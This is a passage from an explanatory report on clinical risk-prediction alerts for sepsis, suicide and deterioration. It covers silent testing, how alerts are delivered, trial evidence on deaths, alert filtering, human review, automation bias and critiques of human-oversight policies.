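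These proofs cover a simplified case in which the model uses one yes-or-no characteristic, the hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. In a real hospital, a falling AUC may simply mean that the model works poorly there. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that successful treatment could help explain poor results such as those from Michigan in 2021. That seems unlikely for the Michigan results, because Kamran and colleagues note that the 2021 study excluded stays in which the model could have triggered an alert.

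Alerts can also make a model appear to perform better without changing anyone's health. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can make a patient more likely to be recorded as a sepsis case. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results, because the model's alerts were live during their study. A large effect is less likely because recorded sepsis rates did not change after the second version's launch, and the AUC in the silent Massachusetts test was within the range Wong and colleagues found.

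A hospital therefore cannot judge a live model by its accuracy alone. Balcarcel and colleagues advise measuring how often clinicians follow its recommendations. If clinicians usually follow them and accuracy falls, the alerts may be working. Both groups of researchers recommend trials to find out whether patients benefit. These trials would randomly give some hospitals, units or teams access to the model and withhold it from others.

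Developers can also predict what would happen to a patient under each possible treatment. This avoids treating a prevented event as evidence of low risk, but it requires good data on past treatments and on the reasons for them.

### Silent testing

Silent testing measures a model's performance before its alerts can change anyone's treatment. Unlike a test on old research data, it also shows how well the model performs with the records available when it makes a prediction.

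At Vanderbilt, Walsh and colleagues connected their suicide risk model to the hospital's record system. When a patient registered for an inpatient stay, emergency visit or outpatient surgery, the software used up to five years of records to predict the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days of discharge. It made about 392 predictions a day. The researchers then read the charts of patients with recorded suicide attempts to confirm that they had intended to die.

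The test revealed several problems before the model could affect anyone's care. The AUC fell from 0.90 in the research data to 0.80 in live use. It was 0.70 in the emergency department and close to chance in the psychiatric service, so launching the model across the whole medical centre at once would have sent psychiatric staff almost useless alerts. The predicted risks also needed correcting.

It also gave the team an estimate of the workload. In the group with the highest predicted risk, there was one recorded suicide attempt for every 271 predictions, a positive predictive value of about 0.4%. A value that low could justify only a response that is harmless and takes very little work.

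The model was more promising for identifying people at low risk. In settings that did not question every patient about suicide, the lowest-risk group accounted for 23,589 predictions, and recorded attempts followed only two. Walsh and colleagues estimate that replacing one-minute interviews with automated screening for the lowest-risk patients would save 50 hours of clinicians' time a month. But the study did not count attempts treated at other hospitals or any deaths by suicide, so the true number of attempts and deaths in this group may be higher.

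Silent testing is harder when a hospital already relies on an older model. Wong and colleagues could not silence both versions of Epic's model because the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care. A hospital can run a new version silently beside the old one, but the old version's alerts will still affect treatment and outcomes.

Rare events also require a much longer test. The Boston hospitals recorded 1,049 sepsis cases during 11 weeks of silent testing, while Vanderbilt recorded 129 suicide attempts, by 85 people, in almost ten months. A smaller mental health service might need to test for years, or combine its results with those of similar services, before it could estimate how many attempts its alerts would miss.

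## How alerts reach clinicians, and whether patients benefit

Once alerts are in use, even an accurate one helps the patient only if clinicians notice it and can then do something they were not already doing.

### Four ways to deliver an alert

A pop-up appears over the clinician's work and stays until she responds. It is hard to miss, but it interrupts her, usually for a false alert.

A clinician in a hurry can easily overlook an icon in the patient's record or a coloured marker beside the patient's name, because neither interrupts their work.

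A ranked list shows the patients with the highest scores to someone who has set aside time to work through them. The suicide prevention programme for US veterans works this way. A service can control the workload by fixing the length of the list, but a patient whose risk rises after the list comes out must wait for the next one. Lists therefore work better for risks that last for weeks than for sepsis.

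A central team can also check alerts first and call the ward only when necessary, as Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses do. In *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration*, Escobar (2020) describes how Kaiser developed this system. At two pilot hospitals, clinicians saw risk scores on dashboards that updated every six hours. At the other 19 hospitals, Kaiser hid the scores from ward staff to limit alert fatigue and had remote nurses monitor hourly scores. It set the alert threshold at an 8% risk of deterioration within 12 hours, which produced one new alert a day for every 35 patients but limited sensitivity to 49%.

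This method demands less attention from ward staff but requires paying other nurses. Besides the remote nurses, each hospital needs a rapid response nurse on duty at all hours with no regular patients. Kaiser spreads the cost of the remote team over 21 hospitals, and Escobar doubts that many other hospitals could do the same.

### A trial of pop-ups against icons

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at Vanderbilt that compared two of these methods, using the suicide risk model the centre had earlier tested silently. The trial ran for six months from August 2022 in neurology clinics for movement disorders, neuromuscular diseases, and behavioural and cognitive conditions. Some neurological diseases, such as Huntington's, raise the risk of suicide, but not all of these clinics routinely asked every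 patient about suicide.

When a patient checked in with a modeled 30-day risk of a suicide attempt of 2% or more, the record system randomly showed the clinician either a pop-up or an icon. This happened in 596 of 7,732 encounters (8%), involving 561 patients and 71 clinicians. The icon was a note in the patient summary that read "elevated suicide risk score", and hovering over it opened the same window that the pop-up group saw automatically. From that window, clinicians could choose to assess the patient with a standard questionnaire or in their own way.

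| | Pop-up | Icon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Encounters | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |
| Suicidal thoughts or attempts recorded within 30 days | 0 | 0 |

Clinicians' odds of choosing to assess a patient were 17.7 times as high with a pop-up (95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8). Walsh and colleagues describe this as an 18-fold higher rate, but the rate was about 11 times as high. After a pop-up, only about half of the clinicians who chose to assess the patient documented an assessment. The others may have assessed the patient without recording it, or may never have done the assessment.

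In the same clinics a year earlier, with no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment in 64 of 832 encounters (8%) with similar predicted risk. Pop-ups nearly tripled that rate, while icons apparently halved it. Part of the apparent fall with icons may be due to different counting methods, because the trial's figures seem to include only assessments that followed a recorded decision to assess, whereas the earlier figure came from a search of all the notes. Clinicians could also receive both kinds of alert, so some may have been reassured when no pop-up appeared.

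The trial shows that a pop-up can prompt a conversation about suicide, but not whether the conversation prevents suicide, because nobody in either group had a recorded attempt. The average predicted risk was about 3.4%, so if the predictions had been accurate, about 19 of the 561 patients would have attempted suicide within 30 days. The predictions were probably much too high for these clinics, although Vanderbilt's records could have missed attempts treated at other hospitals.

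In the earlier silent test, there was one recorded attempt for every 271 predictions in the highest-risk group. At that rate, 596 encounters would produce about two attempts, so zero is less surprising. Even if an alert halved the number of attempts, a trial would need about 13,000 encounters in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

The trial also could not test alert fatigue. Each clinician received an average of four pop-ups in six months, so the response rate may be lower than 42% in a clinic where pop-ups appear every day. Because both groups had some form of alert, the only comparison with ordinary care is with the previous year.

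### What a dismissal rate measures

Published dismissal rates are often much higher than Vanderbilt's, where 58% of pop-ups led to no decision to assess. *Veritas-RPM* (Misro, Sharma and Gowda, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues for override rates above 90% in some settings, and a 2019 paper by Simpson and Lyndon for non-adherence rates between 49% and 96%. It also cites research in which 74% to 99% of alarms from vital-sign monitors needed no action. These figures should not be combined, because the first two describe what staff did and the last describes the quality of the alarms. A monitor that sounds whenever one reading crosses a limit also works differently from a model that weighs dozens of readings.

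*Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for the SCREEN trial in Saudi Arabia, required both the bedside nurse and a physician to acknowledge each sepsis alert. Nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%, according to a summary by Critical Care Reviews. But only 14% of flagged patients had a lactate test within 12 hours, compared with 10% of patients whose alerts the staff could not see.

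A dismissal does not prove that an alert was false. The clinician may already be treating the patient, may have asked about suicide earlier in the visit, may plan to return when the clinic is less busy, or may be wrong to dismiss the alert. Clinicians at Vanderbilt left 40 comments through the alert window, and only four called the alert inappropriate for the patient. Two said the clinician was postponing the assessment, and most of the rest were about whether an assessment had taken place and what it found.

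A high dismissal rate can show that staff are dismissing some true alerts. Suppose 12 of every 100 alerts are true, as with the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan. If staff dismiss 80, they may still have acted on all 12 true alerts. If they dismiss 95, they have acted on only five, so they must have dismissed at least seven true ones. Some of those patients may already have been receiving treatment. To find out, the hospital would have to record the reason for each dismissal and check what happened to the patient.

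### Do alerts reduce deaths?

Three large studies compared deaths with and without alerts. Escobar studied Kaiser's programme as it spread to 19 hospitals between 2016 and 2019. SCREEN ran in five hospitals from 2019 to 2021 and used a simple rule instead of a trained model. The software sent an alert if a patient had at least two of fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state within 12 hours.

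The third study tested CONCERN, a model that uses how often nurses take measurements and write notes to estimate how worried they are. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in 74 units of four hospitals in the northeastern United States. The software showed each patient's risk as a green, yellow or red icon on the patient list, where the whole care team could see it.

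| | Kaiser programme | SCREEN | CONCERN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who received the alert | Remote nurses, who contacted the hospital's rapid response nurse | Ward nurses and physicians | The whole care team, through an icon |
| Comparison group | Hospitals that had not yet started | Wards with silent alerts | Randomly chosen units with no icon |
| Hospital stays compared | 43,949, all with a score above the threshold | 60,055 | 60,893 |
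| Deaths with alerts | 15.8% | 3.2% | 0.55% |
| Deaths without alerts | 20.4% | 3.1% | 0.95% |
| Adjusted risk ratio or hazard ratio (95% interval) | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) | 0.85 (0.77–0.93) | 0.64 (0.53–0.78) |

Death rates differ so much between the studies partly because Kaiser's figures include only patients who reached the alert threshold. The estimated benefits per 1,000 patients monitored are similar, with about three fewer deaths at Kaiser, five in SCREEN after adjustment, and four in CONCERN before adjustment. But each estimate has a weakness that could explain some or all of the reduction in deaths.

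Staff availability and geography determined when most of the Kaiser hospitals launched their alerts. The comparison group included patients from the year before the first launch, so the results may partly reflect a fall in deaths that was already under way. *Digital innovation in healthcare*, a study of 718,000 patients in four English hospital groups, shows how much existing trends can matter. The odds of death fell by 5% to 12% after hospitals introduced sepsis screening tools, but once the researchers allowed for those trends, the fall was statistically significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a tool.

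Escobar adjusted for trends over time, differences between hospitals and how ill patients were. Deaths among patients who never triggered an alert hardly changed (risk ratio 0.97, 95% interval 0.93 to 1.02). This makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation. It also suggests that the alerts did not lead to more deaths among other patients by drawing attention away from them.

It is unclear how the programme saved lives, if it did. Escobar found no clinically important differences in how often staff took vital signs or in what treatments they gave. Fewer patients died without a referral to palliative care, but that would not explain better survival. He could not rule out a wider change in hospital culture as the cause. Kaiser Permanente (2020) itself credits new working routines and close collaboration among staff as well as the software.

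In the SCREEN trial, the share of patients who died was almost the same with and without alerts, so the reported benefit depends entirely on statistical adjustment. The trial switched on alerts in five more wards every two months, in random order, according to HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024). Patients with alerts therefore tended to come later, when the pandemic was worse. On admission, 11.8% of them had COVID-19, compared with 5.2% of the others. Comparing wards within the same period is a reasonable correction, but the result then depends on how well the statistical model describes the pandemic.

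Patients in the alert group also had 24% higher odds of an emergency call for a collapse, 20% higher odds of starting dialysis and 30% higher odds of infection with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger. In a different trial, reported in 2021, Wilson and colleagues found higher mortality with kidney injury alerts in some of the hospitals they studied, so hospitals can't assume that an extra warning is harmless.

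The CONCERN trial has the strongest design of the three because it randomly assigned units to have the icon or not and compared them over the same period. Its main weakness is that the analysis followed patients only until their first serious event, so it did not count the death of someone who had first developed sepsis, had a cardiac arrest or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care. Units with the icon had more of these transfers (hazard ratio 1.25). If the icon prompted staff to transfer dying patients sooner, the analysis would have left out some of their deaths.

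A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the whole result. If patients in the icon group had died and moved to intensive care at the same rates as the others, about 314 would have died and 447 would have moved. Instead, 181 died and 505 moved. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the difference of 133 deaths. But the icon may also have changed which patients moved, so only a count of all deaths in hospital would settle whether transfers explain the result.

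Randomisation also left the groups uneven, with twelve intensive care units among the units without the icon and nine among those with it. Rossetti and colleagues adjusted for time in intensive care. They originally reported a ratio of 0.91 for length of stay, which a later correction changed to 0.96.

### Comparing prompt responses with late ones

Adams and colleagues studied another sepsis system, TREWS, in 2022. Because a clinician had to confirm each alert, their study is the most direct evidence on alerts combined with human judgement. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the main analysis covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts clinicians confirmed within three hours received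 treatment sooner, and the study reported lower mortality.

Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, point out that the study had no control group without TREWS. It compared patients whose alerts staff confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts they did not, and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The analysis also left out false alerts, so it could not measure the harm of unneeded treatment or the time staff spent on patients without sepsis.

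An invented example shows how such a comparison can mislead. Of 1,000 flagged patients with sepsis, 600 have obvious symptoms and a 10% risk of death, and 400 have confusing symptoms and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 80% of the obvious cases but only 30% of the confusing ones. Suppose prompt confirmation helps nobody.

| | Confirmed promptly | Not confirmed promptly |
|---|---:|---:|
| Patients with obvious symptoms | 480 | 120 |
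| Patients with confusing symptoms | 120 | 280 |
| Deaths | 72 of 600 (12%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |

Prompt confirmation of an alert appears to cut deaths by almost a third, even though it had no effect on them. Researchers can adjust for recorded severity of illness, but the records may not show how unclear a patient's condition seemed at the bedside or how busy the ward was.

### What separates the alerts that helped

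The most recent review of randomised trials did not find that alerts in general reduce deaths. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, included 28 trials and pooled deaths from the six most comparable. The odds ratio for death was 1.22 for alerts from predictive models (95% credible interval 0.61 to 2.31) and 0.91 for alerts from simple rules (0.35 to 2.30). These intervals are wide enough to include a large benefit or serious harm. Yin and colleagues left CONCERN out of the pooled analysis because it included intensive care units, and used SCREEN only in a secondary analysis because it followed patients for longer than 30 days. The main estimates therefore exclude the two largest randomised trials with favourable results.

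Alerts may be more likely to succeed when they give someone new information. Both CONCERN and the first Epic sepsis model learn from what clinicians do when they are worried. But Epic's alerts often went to doctors who had already acted on the same suspicion, while CONCERN's icon can show a nurse's worry to a doctor who does not yet share it. This may also be why an icon could work for CONCERN but fail at Vanderbilt. A hospital team looks at its patient list many times over several days, whereas a neurologist may see a patient once, briefly, about something else.

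The benefit to patients may also depend on whether a particular person has the time and authority to respond. In a randomised trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, the alert also went to a pharmacist. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours in the alert group and 3.0 hours in the other group. Patients in the alert group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days in the other group. Escobar contrasts Kaiser's programme with an automated warning score studied by Bedoya and colleagues. Frontline nurses largely ignored that score, and it changed neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care.

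Neither explanation fits every case. In an earlier randomised trial, Kollef and colleagues sent alerts to a rapid response team that had the time and authority to act. Patients went home sooner, but their death rate was no lower. The CONCERN hospitals, by contrast, kept their existing procedures and added only the icon.

The comparison is also confounded because the programmes differed in their models, patients, staffing and responses. No outcome study compared hospitals using a model with remote nurses to hospitals using the same model without them. Vanderbilt's trial varied only how alerts were delivered, but it was far too small to measure outcomes. Yin and colleagues found no trial that directly compared simple rules, predictive models and continuous monitoring. The evidence does not justify choosing a system for having a more advanced algorithm.

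### Sending fewer alerts

If staff ignore alerts because there are too many, sending fewer may help more patients, even if some true alerts disappear. The number of patients who benefit depends on a product:

true alerts acted on = true alerts sent × share of them that staff act on

If a change removes a share t of the true alerts, the share of true alerts that staff act on must grow by a factor of more than 1 ÷ (1 − t) to make up for the loss. Losing 10% of true alerts is worthwhile if staff then act on 47% of the remaining ones, up from 42%. If half are lost, that share must more than double.

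**Silencing repeats.** Silencing reduces repeat alerts but can hide a later, true one. A hospital can limit this risk by ending the silence if the score rises well above its earlier level, and by starting it only after someone has examined the patient, not whenever a clinician closes the alert window.

A hospital can tier its alerts by reserving pop-ups for the highest scores and using icons for the rest. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 40 will have the event, and 20 of those 40 are among the 200 patients with the highest scores. If staff respond to true alerts at the rates seen at Vanderbilt, pop-ups for everyone would interrupt them 1,000 times and lead them to assess about 17 of the 40. Tiers would reduce the interruptions to 200, but staff would assess only about nine of the 40. To assess 17, they would have to respond to about 80% of the remaining pop-ups. Tiers make more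 sense when the top group contains most of the true alerts, or when the lower group gets a scheduled review instead of an icon.

**Automatic filters.** A second program can check each alert before anyone sees it. Veritas-RPM, which Misro and colleagues designed for patients monitored at home, checks for harmless causes such as a loose sensor, exercise or a long-standing condition. In a simulation, it suppressed 82 of 98 false alarms (84%). The simulated patients came from the same list of false-alarm patterns that the test was meant to cover. Two of the three designers work for the company YouDiagnose.

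A bigger problem is that all 98 cases were false alarms. A filter that blocked every alert would have scored 100%, so the result doesn't show how many true alerts Veritas-RPM would suppress. One of its example rules treats an oxygen level of 86% or more as acceptable in a patient with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition that often keeps oxygen low. If pneumonia lowered such a patient's oxygen from its usual 93% to 87%, that rule on its own would hide a true alert.

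The potential gain is still large. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are true, and a filter removes 84% of the false ones and five of the true ones. Staff would then receive 197 alerts, and the PPV would rise from 5% to 23%. A hospital can measure in advance whether a real filter loses five true alerts or 25, by running it silently on live alerts and counting the patients who deteriorated after it would have suppressed their only warning.

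## What a human reviewer can and cannot correct

A human reviewer works much like an automatic filter, removing false alerts while trying to keep the true ones. Statistically, the review is a second test that staff apply only to people the model has already flagged.

### Review as a second test

The system in the example of 100,000 people raised 5,225 alerts, of which 250 were true. Suppose reviewers keep 80% of the true alerts and dismiss 90% of the false ones. The table shows the result, and what happens if they dismiss only half of the false ones.

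| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before review | 250 | 4,975 | 4.8% |
| After review, 90% of false alerts dismissed | 200 | 498 | 29% |
| After review, 50% of false alerts dismissed | 200 | 2,488 | 7.4% |

In the favourable case, the PPV rises from 4.8% to 29%. But the reviewers also dismiss 50 true alerts, so the sensitivity of the whole process falls from 50% to 40%. Review cannot raise sensitivity, because reviewers do not see the 250 people with the event who triggered no alert.

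People whose alerts are dismissed can still be at risk. In the favourable case, reviewers dismiss about 4,530 alerts, and 50 of those people go on to have the event. Their risk is 1.1%, more than twice the average for everyone monitored.

The less favourable case is likely when reviewers see only the record the model used. A false alert usually concerns someone whose past diagnoses, recent admissions or abnormal results look worrying, and the same entries will worry a human reader. A review with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 50% has a likelihood ratio of 1.6, compared with 8 in the favourable case.

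Both reviews take the same amount of time. At 15 minutes an alert, 5,225 alerts take about 1,300 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work for one person. This works out to six and a half hours for each true alert kept. Spending that time rereading records achieves little, whereas phoning the patient might provide information missing from the model's data.

### How well clinicians judge suicide risk

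A human reviewer may not reach a specificity of 90%. A yes-or-no judgement with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% has an AUC of 0.85, the average of the two. With the same sensitivity and a specificity of 50%, the AUC is 0.65. Clinicians' ratings of suicide risk mostly have AUCs closer to 0.65 than to 0.85.

*Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes the largest recent study, from Mass General Brigham. A team led by Kate Bentley, Chris Kennedy and Taylor Burke examined assessments of 89,957 patients by 2,577 clinicians at 12 hospitals. The clinicians had asked about suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, recorded risk and protective factors, and rated each patient's risk as minimal, low, moderate or high. The researchers checked for emergency visits with a diagnosis code for a suicide attempt within 90 days of the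 assessment. They also built models from the 87 items that clinicians had recorded.

| Where the assessment took place | Attempts within 90 days | AUC of clinicians' ratings | AUC of models using the recorded items |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Outpatient clinics | 0.12% | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Inpatient wards | 0.79% | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Emergency departments | 2.40% | 0.60 | 0.76 |

The models used only information that the clinicians also had. The clinicians had collected facts that predict suicide attempts fairly well, but they lost some of that predictive value when they condensed the facts into one of four labels.

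The comparison is somewhat unfair to the clinicians. A four-level rating can't rank two patients at the same level, while a model gives each patient a separate score. Clinicians also act on their ratings, so if treatment prevents the predicted outcome, the high rating counts as a mistake, as it does with alerts.

*Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) reports similar results from a smaller study that also surveyed the patients. It covered 1,818 adults who came to Massachusetts General Hospital's emergency department with psychiatric problems. Clinicians estimated each patient's chance of a suicide attempt, software calculated a score from the patient's earlier records, and the patient answered questions on a tablet for about 25 minutes.

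| Source of the prediction | AUC at one month | AUC at six months |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clinician's assessment | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Health record | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Patient's own answers | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| All three combined | 0.78 | 0.78 |

At one month, the differences were small compared with the uncertainty in a test group of this size. At six months, the patients' answers were clearly more useful than the clinicians' assessments, and adding those assessments to the answers did not improve the AUC. The comparison is again imperfect, because the researchers asked clinicians how likely an attempt would be without treatment. About a third of the patients did not complete the six-month follow-up survey, although the researchers also searched medical records for attempts.

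These results are evidence against asking a reviewer to improve on a model's risk estimate using the same facts. Clinicians can still be useful reviewers even if they rank patients no better than a model does. For example, a clinician can learn that a patient has just lost her home, or decide what help would suit her.

### Asking the person concerned

Patients can report things their records don't contain, such as how they feel today. Nock and colleagues cite research showing that people often disclose more on a computer than face to face. In their own study, 20 questions combined with the patient's record predicted suicide attempts almost as well as the full set of questions. A reviewer with limited time could therefore begin with a short questionnaire.

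Wilimitis, Turer and colleagues (2022), in *Integration of Face-to-Face Screening With Real-time Machine Learning*, tested this combination on 120,398 visits at Vanderbilt. Nurses asked patients up to six questions about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, while a suicide risk model ran silently. Patients attempted suicide within 30 days of 205 visits (0.17%). The model alone had an AUC of 0.73, the questionnaire 0.82, and the two together 0.87 to 0.89, depending on how the researchers combined them.

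The gain depends heavily on the threshold. Among the top 5% of scores, the model caught 17% of attempts with a PPV of 0.6%. The questionnaire caught 73% with a PPV of 2.5%, and the combined versions did no better, with 70% to 76% caught and a PPV of 2.3% to 2.6%. A clinic that could follow up only one patient in 20 would have gained almost nothing by adding the model to the questionnaire.

The model helped with patients further down the ranking. Most patients answered no to every question, so the questionnaire could not distinguish between them, yet about 31% of the attempts followed such visits. The combination with the highest AUC used the questionnaire when a patient reported suicidal thoughts or behaviour, and the model when a patient reported none. The questionnaire was most accurate for the next seven days and became less accurate as the prediction period lengthened to six months, while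 the model became slightly more accurate.

The study may make the questionnaire look more accurate than it is, because staff in outpatient clinics often used it only when something had already worried them. But the record system recommended help after a positive answer, which may have prevented some attempts and made the questionnaire look less accurate.

The questionnaire did much worse at the Indian Health Service facility that Goklish and colleagues studied. They tested the questionnaire with their own model, at the threshold that flagged roughly the top 5% of scores.

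| Rule for flagging a patient | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---:|---:|
| Positive questionnaire | 18% | 2.2% |
| High model score | 43% | 3.5% |
| Either one | 48% | 2.7% |
| Both | 13% | 5.0% |

Requiring both a model flag and a positive questionnaire works like adding the second test in the worked example, but the result was disappointing. On its own, a positive questionnaire multiplied the odds of a suicide attempt or death by about 6, but among patients the model had already flagged, it did so by only about 1.5. The PPV reached 5%, compared with about 18% if the two tests had been independent. One likely reason is that the model's inputs already included patients' earlier questionnaire results and recorded suicidal thoughts. The estimate is rough because only about 13 visits that preceded an attempt or death met both conditions.

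The questionnaire also missed most of the patients who attempted or died by suicide. Of these 55 patients, 41 had not given a positive answer at any emergency visit in the preceding 90 days, including everyone who died. Goklish and colleagues note that nobody has validated the questionnaire in American Indian populations. They suggest that its wording, the way staff ask the questions or patients' distrust of health services may affect the answers. A "no" on a form is therefore weak grounds for dismissing an alert, especially where patients have reason to be guarded.

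Goklish and colleagues recommend against asking only the patients whom the model flags, because a clinic could hardly justify not asking someone with a low score. They propose using the model as a check on staff, prompting a clinician to reassess a patient who answered no but had a high score, or one whom staff had never asked, as happened at more than a third of visits. This can find people whom the questionnaire missed, but it also produces more false alerts. In *Screening and Risk Algorithms for Detecting Pediatric Suicide Risk* (2025), a study of children's emergency care by Aseltine and colleagues, the algorithm also did better, identifying 51% of later suicide attempts compared with 37% for questionnaires, as Goklish and colleagues report.

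### Automation bias

Reviewers can also rely too heavily on software, a tendency called automation bias. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of resulting mistake, commission errors and omission errors. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. For example, a doctor might treat a patient for sepsis because of an alert and overlook signs of another illness. In an omission error, someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it.

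In a 2022–2023 experiment on commission errors, Jabbour and colleagues showed clinicians in 13 US states nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, they randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see AI predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points when clinicians saw a standard model's predictions with explanations. Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and that adding explanations did not restore it.

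The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. This should have exposed the fault. A list of the factors behind a score may therefore fail to protect a reviewer, even when it reveals the error.

Experience only partly helps reviewers correct wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

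Newer studies involve chatbots and a wider range of staff. In June 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi's team began *Trust or Verify?*, a randomised trial with 50 participants, to test whether wrong advice from a large language model misleads physicians who have had AI training and can choose whether to consult the model. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, reports that physicians in a randomised trial of this kind showed significant automation bias.

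In the 2026 pilot study *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect AI recommendations even though they reported trusting them less than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists looking at images in their own field relied mainly on their own judgement and followed correct advice more than incorrect advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, notes that people defer to software more when its output is hard to check. A reviewer can check a sepsis alert by examining the patient but cannot check a 90-day prediction of suicide when it arrives.

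All of these experiments used written cases, images or simulations, and most of the advice in the mammogram study was correct. Most alerts for rare events, by contrast, are false. In the worked example only one in 21 is true, so reviewers may learn to distrust alerts, which is how alert fatigue begins. De-Arteaga and colleagues call the general tendency to reject software after seeing it fail "algorithm aversion". They note that researchers have mostly found algorithm aversion in studies of predicting future behaviour, and automation bias in studies of diagnosis and monitoring. The results from Jabbour and colleagues may therefore apply better to sepsis alerts than to suicide risk scores.

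Staff may also look less carefully at patients who have no alert. In the example, half of all events occur in this group, but 99.7% of the people in it do not have the event, so staff will find that no alert almost always means no event. The experiments can't measure this effect because they all gave clinicians an output to consider.

As a precaution, reviewers can record their own judgement before seeing the AI output. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians make their own initial assessment, actively look for contradictions between the AI output and the patient's condition, and train with deliberately wrong recommendations. A reviewer will still know that an alert has arrived, but the software could hide the score and its reasons until she has written down her assessment.

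### When staff overrode a faulty score

Experiments on invented cases may exaggerate how readily people follow a machine when a real person's safety is at stake. A software fault at a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allowed De-Arteaga and colleagues to study this with real cases. Staff there decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care or be the subject of another report.

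The county later discovered that some scores were wrong. Database queries had returned zeros for history that existed, so the model had calculated those scores as if there were none. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Staff often noticed that something was wrong. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% of those whose true score was higher for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Among the reports sent for investigation, social workers opened a case for more than half of those with underestimated scores, compared with 15% of the rest, so the extra investigations do not appear to have been random. For children whose recalculated score was in the highest group, staff were about equally likely to send the report for investigation whatever score the screen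 showed, even if it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were less successful with scores that were too high. A very high score triggered a "mandatory" investigation, which they could decline only with a supervisor's approval. They investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake. They showed little sign of recognising overestimates among scores below the mandatory range.

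De-Arteaga and colleagues attribute the good results partly to working conditions. Staff heard the call itself, could look up the original records and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they could see history that the model had missed. The study can't separate the effects of these conditions. The "true score" is what the model would have calculated from correct data, and that score may also have been wrong about the child. Many of the errors were also small.

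Unlike most alert systems, the hotline also had staff consider every call, whatever its score, which allowed them to help children whose scores were too low. A hospital or school whose reviewers open only flagged cases loses this protection.

### Can a reviewer make a bad system look safe?

Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that requiring human review can do harm by making people comfortable with systems they should reject. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policies. Twenty restrict decisions made by software alone, 14 stress that a person must have discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

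Green first argues that people can't reliably provide the protection these policies are meant to ensure. An institution can satisfy a ban on fully automated decisions by adding someone who approves every output. Discretion allows people to correct errors, but US judges have often used it to detain defendants whom a risk tool recommended for release, and to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Green also sees a contradiction in buying software because it predicts better than an institution's staff, then asking the same staff to catch its mistakes.

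If human review does not work, it gives the public false reassurance and shifts blame from the leaders who chose the system to the employees who operate it. Green gives the example of a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

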